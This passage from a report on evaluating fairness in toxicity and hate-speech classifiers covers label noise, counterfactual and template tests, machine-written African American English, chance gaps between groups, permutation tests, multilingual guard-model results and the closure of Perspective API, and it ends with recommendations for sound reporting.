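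Their argument applies especially well to dialect, because the detector's estimate depends only on the text. A single classifier powerful enough to recognise AAE could make the same decisions as a general classifier, a detector and a specialist combined, and either design gives identical texts the same decision, whoever wrote them. Explicit routing lets developers measure each part's mistakes, but it leaves the specialist with little data to learn from. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) suggests a compromise when group membership is available: giving it to a single classifier as an additional input. Applied to dialect, this would let the classifier treat AAE differently where necessary while learning from all the data.

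The most serious objection, raised by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, is that making a system less sensitive to one dialect also gives its speakers less protection from abuse. Two of the three work for a moderation company. They tested five systems in eleven languages and found that a language the system understood badly could look the most fairly treated if they counted only false positives. The same risk appears in the hate results from Halevy and colleagues, where the FPR on AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8% while the share of hateful AAE tweets missed rose to almost 80%.

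A system could reduce this risk by sending disagreements between the classifiers to human reviewers instead of letting the specialist remove flags. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tests a version of this idea on English, Tamil and a mixture of the two. A message goes to review if the classifier's decisions differ between versions. On Halevy and colleagues' hate data, the general classifier would flag about 43 AAE tweets and the specialist would clear about 29 of them, but annotators had labelled nearly half of those 29 hateful. Reviewers who know AAE could read the 29 and restore the harmless ones without letting the rest through.

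## Why measured fairness gains can mislead

The annotators may have mislabelled some of those 29 tweets. If so, the specialist made better decisions than the results suggest. Wrong labels, unrealistic test sentences, small samples and changes in the tools that researchers compare against can all hide a real gain in fairness or create the appearance of one.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmless texts in African American English (AAE), and annotators wrongly labelled 40 of them toxic. It also contains 100 harmful texts with correct labels. An old classifier has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, and a new one mostly avoids them. The table gives each classifier's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), as measured from the labels and as they really are.

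| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 60 harmless texts labelled harmless | 6 | 6 |
| Flagged, of the 40 harmless texts labelled toxic | 36 | 6 |
| Flagged, of the 100 harmful texts | 90 | 90 |
| Measured FPR | 10% | 10% |
| True FPR | 42% | 12% |
| Measured FNR | 10% | 31% |
| True FNR | 10% | 10% |

The new classifier wrongly flags far fewer texts and catches just as much abuse. But a developer who trusted the labels would see no change in the FPR and three times as many misses, because every mislabelled text that the new classifier correctly leaves up counts as a miss. The measured FPR can also improve when a classifier has become slightly worse. If the new classifier flagged 3 of the 60 correctly labelled harmless texts and all 40 of the mislabelled ones, its measured FPR would halve to 5% while its true FPR rose to 43%.

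Mislabelling also leaves fewer texts for measuring the FPR. With 6 of 60 texts flagged, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%. In the Davidson test set, which had about 13 AAE tweets labelled harmless, one tweet changes the FPR by nearly eight percentage points. Halevy and colleagues therefore also compared flag rates, which don't depend on labels.

Developers can work out how wrong a measured rate might be without knowing which labels are wrong. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived limits for programs that predict reoffending, where the data record only arrests. The same reasoning applies to text. If a classifier flags *F* of the *H* texts labelled harmless, and annotators wrongly labelled another *m* harmless texts toxic, then

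*F* / (*H* + *m*) ≤ true FPR ≤ (*F* + *m*) / (*H* + *m*).

In the example, the true FPR could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. A developer could estimate *m* by having people who know the dialect recheck a sample of the labels.

Fogliato and colleagues applied their limits to COMPAS, one such program. They assumed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, which would make white and Black defendants equally likely to reoffend. Under that assumption, the true FPR for white defendants could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%, compared with the measured 23%. In most of the scenarios they considered, the racial gaps would be larger than measured.

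Fairness constraints can do harm if they rely on faulty labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which the labels for group A are correct, but a quarter of those for group B are wrong. In moderation terms, the constrained classifier appears to catch 50% of the harmful texts about each group, but it actually catches 50% for group A and 67% for group B. Another classifier would catch all the harmful texts about group A and the same 67% for group B, but the constraint rules it out because it looks unequal when measured against the faulty labels. Equalising the measured rates therefore hurts group A without helping group B.

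Standard test sets contain labelling errors. Zhou and colleagues found many in the Founta dataset and print three examples. In one, annotators may have labelled a tweet toxic because of a mild swear word, and in another they may have overlooked hostility towards white people. A classifier trained on the easiest third of the data repeated all three errors, and each one counted as a correct decision in the test.

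### Swapped identities and reworded templates

Counterfactual tests make a different assumption, that every version of a text deserves the same score. This is wrong for the question about "a cool straight bar" that Sturman and colleagues removed from their data. Suppose a classifier scored it 0.35 and the original question about "a cool LGBTQ+ bar" 0.05. The difference would be defensible, because only the "straight bar" version could imply a wish to exclude people. But the variance would be 0.0225, about two thirds of the variance for the biased scores on the Jewish and Catholic meme requests. If such pairs stay in the data, training a classifier to reduce the variance would make it worse at recognising exclusion.

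Swapping the group named in a text is especially likely to make its label wrong when the text expresses a stereotype. If a sentence is toxic only because of a stereotype about one of seven religions, copying its label to the other six versions could create six wrong labels. Garg and colleagues explain that harmless sentences cause fewer problems, because the copied label is wrong only if the sentence happens to match a stereotype about the new group. Fairness results for harmless texts alone are therefore easier to trust than results that also include harmful texts, such as Sturman and colleagues' headline figures.

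Templates avoid some of these problems because they can be written to suit every group, but their wording strongly affects the results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five of Jigsaw's templates for testing toxicity classifiers and wrote 43 variations with much the same meaning, such as changing "is a" to "can be described as a". They trained one classifier and tested it on both sets.

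| Sum of gaps between identity terms | Original templates | Reworded templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 7.69 | 5.78 | −25% |
| FNR | 1.22 | 2.77 | +127% |

The 25% drop came entirely from rewording, and it is almost as large as the 29% improvement that Dixon and colleagues achieved by balancing their training data. They tested both classifiers on the same sentences, so their improvement can't have come from rewording, but different templates might have given a very different percentage. In Seshadri and colleagues' test, one template supplied about 95% of the sentences, so the totals mostly reflect one phrasing.

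Simple word swaps can also miss bias. Fryer and colleagues found that swapping one religion for another changed Perspective's average score very little, and less than having a language model rewrite the text. They suspect that Perspective treated all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. If so, a swap test could show almost no difference even though the scores for every religion were too high.

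### Machine-written dialect

Tests of dialect bias often use African American English (AAE) written by a program or language model. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, call such rewrites "useful, but not unproblematic proxies". They cite an experiment on reasoning questions in which models' performance dropped much less with rule-based AAE than with human-written AAE.

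A linguist checked 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers, each five turns long, for five grammatical features, such as the habitual "be", and found none of them in 37 excerpts. Rewriting every sentence to include a dialect marker would therefore produce text much more heavily marked than a lot of real conversation.

Language models also use AAE features in the wrong proportions. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write tweets and interviews in AAE and compared them with real ones. The habitual "be" appeared in about 44 of every 10,000 sentences in the real tweets, but only 4 in Llama's. In the interviews, one model used "ain't" about three times as often as the human speakers, while another hardly used it. Poverty, gangs and absent fathers also came up repeatedly in the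 invented interviews. A safety classifier might score such texts higher because of their subject, and a tester could mistake this for an effect of the dialect. Rewriting existing texts mostly avoids this problem.

People may not notice these distortions. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans generally rated model-written continuations of AAE texts as highly as the originals, or higher, for coherence and for sounding like something a Black American might say. When asked how far they agreed that each text contained features of AAE, they gave real tweets an average of −0.57, where negative ratings mean disagreement, and GPT's an average of 0.99. They may therefore have accepted the models' text partly because its dialect was more conspicuous than in real tweets. A classifier that performs well on such text could still do badly on ordinary AAE, or the reverse, so developers need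 at least one test on texts written by AAE speakers.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Even with perfect labels and realistic texts, a test can show differences between groups where none exist. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts about every group. With 100 texts per group, some measured rates will be too high and others too low, so the highest and lowest will be far apart. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this and calculated the average gap between the two, in percentage points.

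| Number of groups | 50 texts each | 100 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten groups of 100 texts each, a perfectly equal classifier would still show an average gap of 9.2 points. Adding groups widens this gap, and quadrupling the number of texts in each group only halves it.

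Chance differences between groups can also make a useless correction look effective. If ten groups of 100 texts each had a true FPR of 10%, the highest measured FPR among them would be about 15%. If a developer retrained the classifier to help that group and tested it on new texts, the group's measured FPR would probably fall back towards 10% even if the retraining had done nothing. Fair data reweighting (FDW) carries this risk because it uses measured errors to decide which subgroups to favour. Developers should therefore test the old and new classifiers on the same new texts.

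Reducing the FPR for every group also shrinks the gap expected by chance. If a new classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts about each group instead of 10%, the expected gap would fall from about nine percentage points to four. The developer could report that the gap had more than halved, although both classifiers treated the groups equally.

### Why the usual confidence interval fails

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test texts, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. If the method works, about 95% of such intervals contain the true gap.

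The method doesn't work for the gap between the best and worst groups. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten groups, the interval never contained a true gap of zero, because the highest measured rate minus the lowest can't be negative and is almost always positive. When the true gap was ten points, the interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time. Resampling makes the problem worse because it adds random variation to measured rates that already contain some.

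They recommend a permutation test instead:

1. The tester lists the decisions on harmless texts, recording which ones were mistakes.
2. The tester shuffles those outcomes randomly among the groups, keeping each group's number of texts the same, and recalculates the gap.
3. After thousands of shuffles, the average gap shows what chance alone would produce. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

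If the texts come from templates, the tester should shuffle whole templates, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on every sentence from one template.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, propose a different measure that uses every group instead of only the best and worst. They show that several common summaries of group differences are too high on average, and that this is easiest to correct for the variance:

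corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average sampling variance.

The sampling variance of a rate *p* measured on *n* texts is *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. For an FPR of 10% measured on 100 texts, it is 0.0009. If the measured FPRs have a variance of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of five percentage points), subtracting the sampling variance gives a corrected variance of 0.0016 (a standard deviation of four points). A negative result is reported as zero.

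A bootstrap adds a second layer of sampling variance, so the correction subtracts roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance when this method was tested on 100 simulated groups of 50 people each.

| True error rates | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
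| Different between groups | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people with high incomes from census records. The share of high earners it found clearly differed by race and age under the ordinary intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, with only about 15 people over 85 in the test set. The data were therefore insufficient to determine whether the classifier treated the groups equally.

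Larger tests are the best remedy. According to Sabadin and colleagues, if most groups have an error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 texts per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. A developer needs that many harmless texts per group to compare FPRs, and the same number of harmful texts to compare FNRs. For the 18 subgroups in Sturman and colleagues' public dataset, comparing both rates would take 7,200 texts to detect a ten-point difference and 28,800 to detect a five-point difference.

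### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues applied their method to a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. They used HateCheck, which includes harmless sentences that resemble hate, and a multilingual version that native speakers wrote or checked. For harmful sentences, they used only hateful ones without slurs, swearing or open insults. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful sentences missed.

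| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

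The two larger guard models flagged 26.2% and 60.7% of the harmless English sentences. These rates would be much lower on ordinary messages, few of which quote hate or contain reclaimed slurs.

The Hindi results show why the FPR can mislead on its own. Four of the five systems missed 40% to 100% of the hateful Hindi sentences. Judged only by false positives, they would still seem to treat Hindi speakers best, because they flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. The word list's FPR was zero because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and couldn't match any words in the test sentences, which use the Latin alphabet, as many Hindi speakers do online.

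A debiased ensemble could look fairer for the same reason if a correction made it respond less to all text written in AAE. The FNR would reveal the problem, and the area under the curve (AUC) would show whether a different threshold could fix it. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the AUC was 0.84 in English but 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than chance. Native speakers who judged the same Hindi sentences were right 92% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless cases.

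The permutation test also shows that some differences in FPR between languages are no larger than expected by chance. The larger Qwen3Guard's FPRs differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 11.6. Its miss rates differed by 68.6 points, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance. Sabadin and colleagues say that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic the most and protects it poorly. The miss rates support the claim of poor protection, but by their own test, PolyGuard's differences in FPR between languages were no larger than expected by chance.

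The guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. They were tested on a different task, so the error rates don't show how well they do their intended one. The test sentences also differed between languages in ways beyond translation. Native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding co-founded it, and Kingston advises it. They argue that systems should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach Tuteliq develops. They found faults in existing systems but didn't test that alternative. They used only public models and sentences, and released their code and each system's decisions, so other researchers can check the figures.

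### Comparisons after Perspective closes

Many fairness studies use Perspective as a point of comparison. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other classifiers, another 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data.

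Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting researchers choose a fixed version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of opening passages for language models to continue. Perspective had originally rated about 22,000 of them toxic. In February 2023, the average toxicity score was 34% lower. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 passages had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark.

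If a team had compared its new ensemble in 2023 with Perspective's published results from 2020, part of any difference could have come from Jigsaw's updates to Perspective. Until now, the team could at least have run the current version on its own test texts. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to do that or check an old score.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But the archive doesn't cover new word swaps or translations of tweets from AAE into standard English, so researchers can test Perspective on those only if someone scores them before the service closes. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, so some scores will become unusable if the original posts disappear.

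A new classifier sets a new baseline and may have the same problems as the old one. Detoxify, one of the source classifiers in Sturman and colleagues' ensemble, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service offers a "latest" version that the company can change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or calibrated open models with clear version numbers.

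They also describe a circular use of Perspective, in which researchers trained classifiers on labels taken from its scores and then judged the classifiers by those same scores. In such a test, a classifier that had overcome Perspective's tendency to over-flag AAE would appear less accurate than one that shared it.

### What a sound evaluation would report

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate detection, only 20 of which fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies.

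Developers of a debiased ensemble should report each group's FPR and FNR at the threshold the company will use, with the number of texts and a confidence interval for each rate. They should also report each group's AUC, because customers may choose other thresholds. They should choose the groups and thresholds before seeing the test results, so they can't pick the comparison that looks best.

Researchers should run several systems on the same texts: each source classifier, the uncorrected ensemble, an ensemble trained on the added data without reweighting, and the final version. Otherwise readers can't tell which change helped. Researchers should also train each ensemble several times.

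Testing both systems on the same texts also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the uncorrected ensemble wrongly flags 96 of 800 harmless texts about a group and the corrected one flags 56, so the FPR falls from 12% to 7%. If each system had been tested on a different set of 800 texts, the 95% interval for that five-point reduction would run from 2.1 to 7.9 points. If both were tested on the same 800 texts, and the correction removed 52 flags and added 12, the interval would narrow to between 3.1 and 6.9 points.

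An evaluation should report the gap between the best and worst groups alongside the gap expected by chance, name the worst-served group, and give its error rate. If the ensemble narrows the gap by missing more abuse of one group, this will show up in that group's false negative rate. The harmful texts should include some without slurs or swearing, since a system can catch the others just by reacting to particular words.

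Developers should also say who labelled the texts and how often the annotators disagreed. People who know the dialect or belong to the group can recheck a random sample, and developers can use the result to report a range for the true FPR. If the fairness gain disappears at some values in that range, more data from the same annotators won't show whether the gain is real.

The test should combine real messages with counterfactual sets, and people should check whether each swap leaves the correct label unchanged. All versions of a text must stay together in either the training data or the test data. For African American English (AAE), developers need texts written by people who use the dialect.

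An ensemble depends on classifiers that other companies may change or withdraw. Its developers should record the version of each source classifier and the date they collected its scores, and publish those scores if the licences allow. Other researchers could then retrain the ensemble and repeat the comparison even after a source classifier goes offline.
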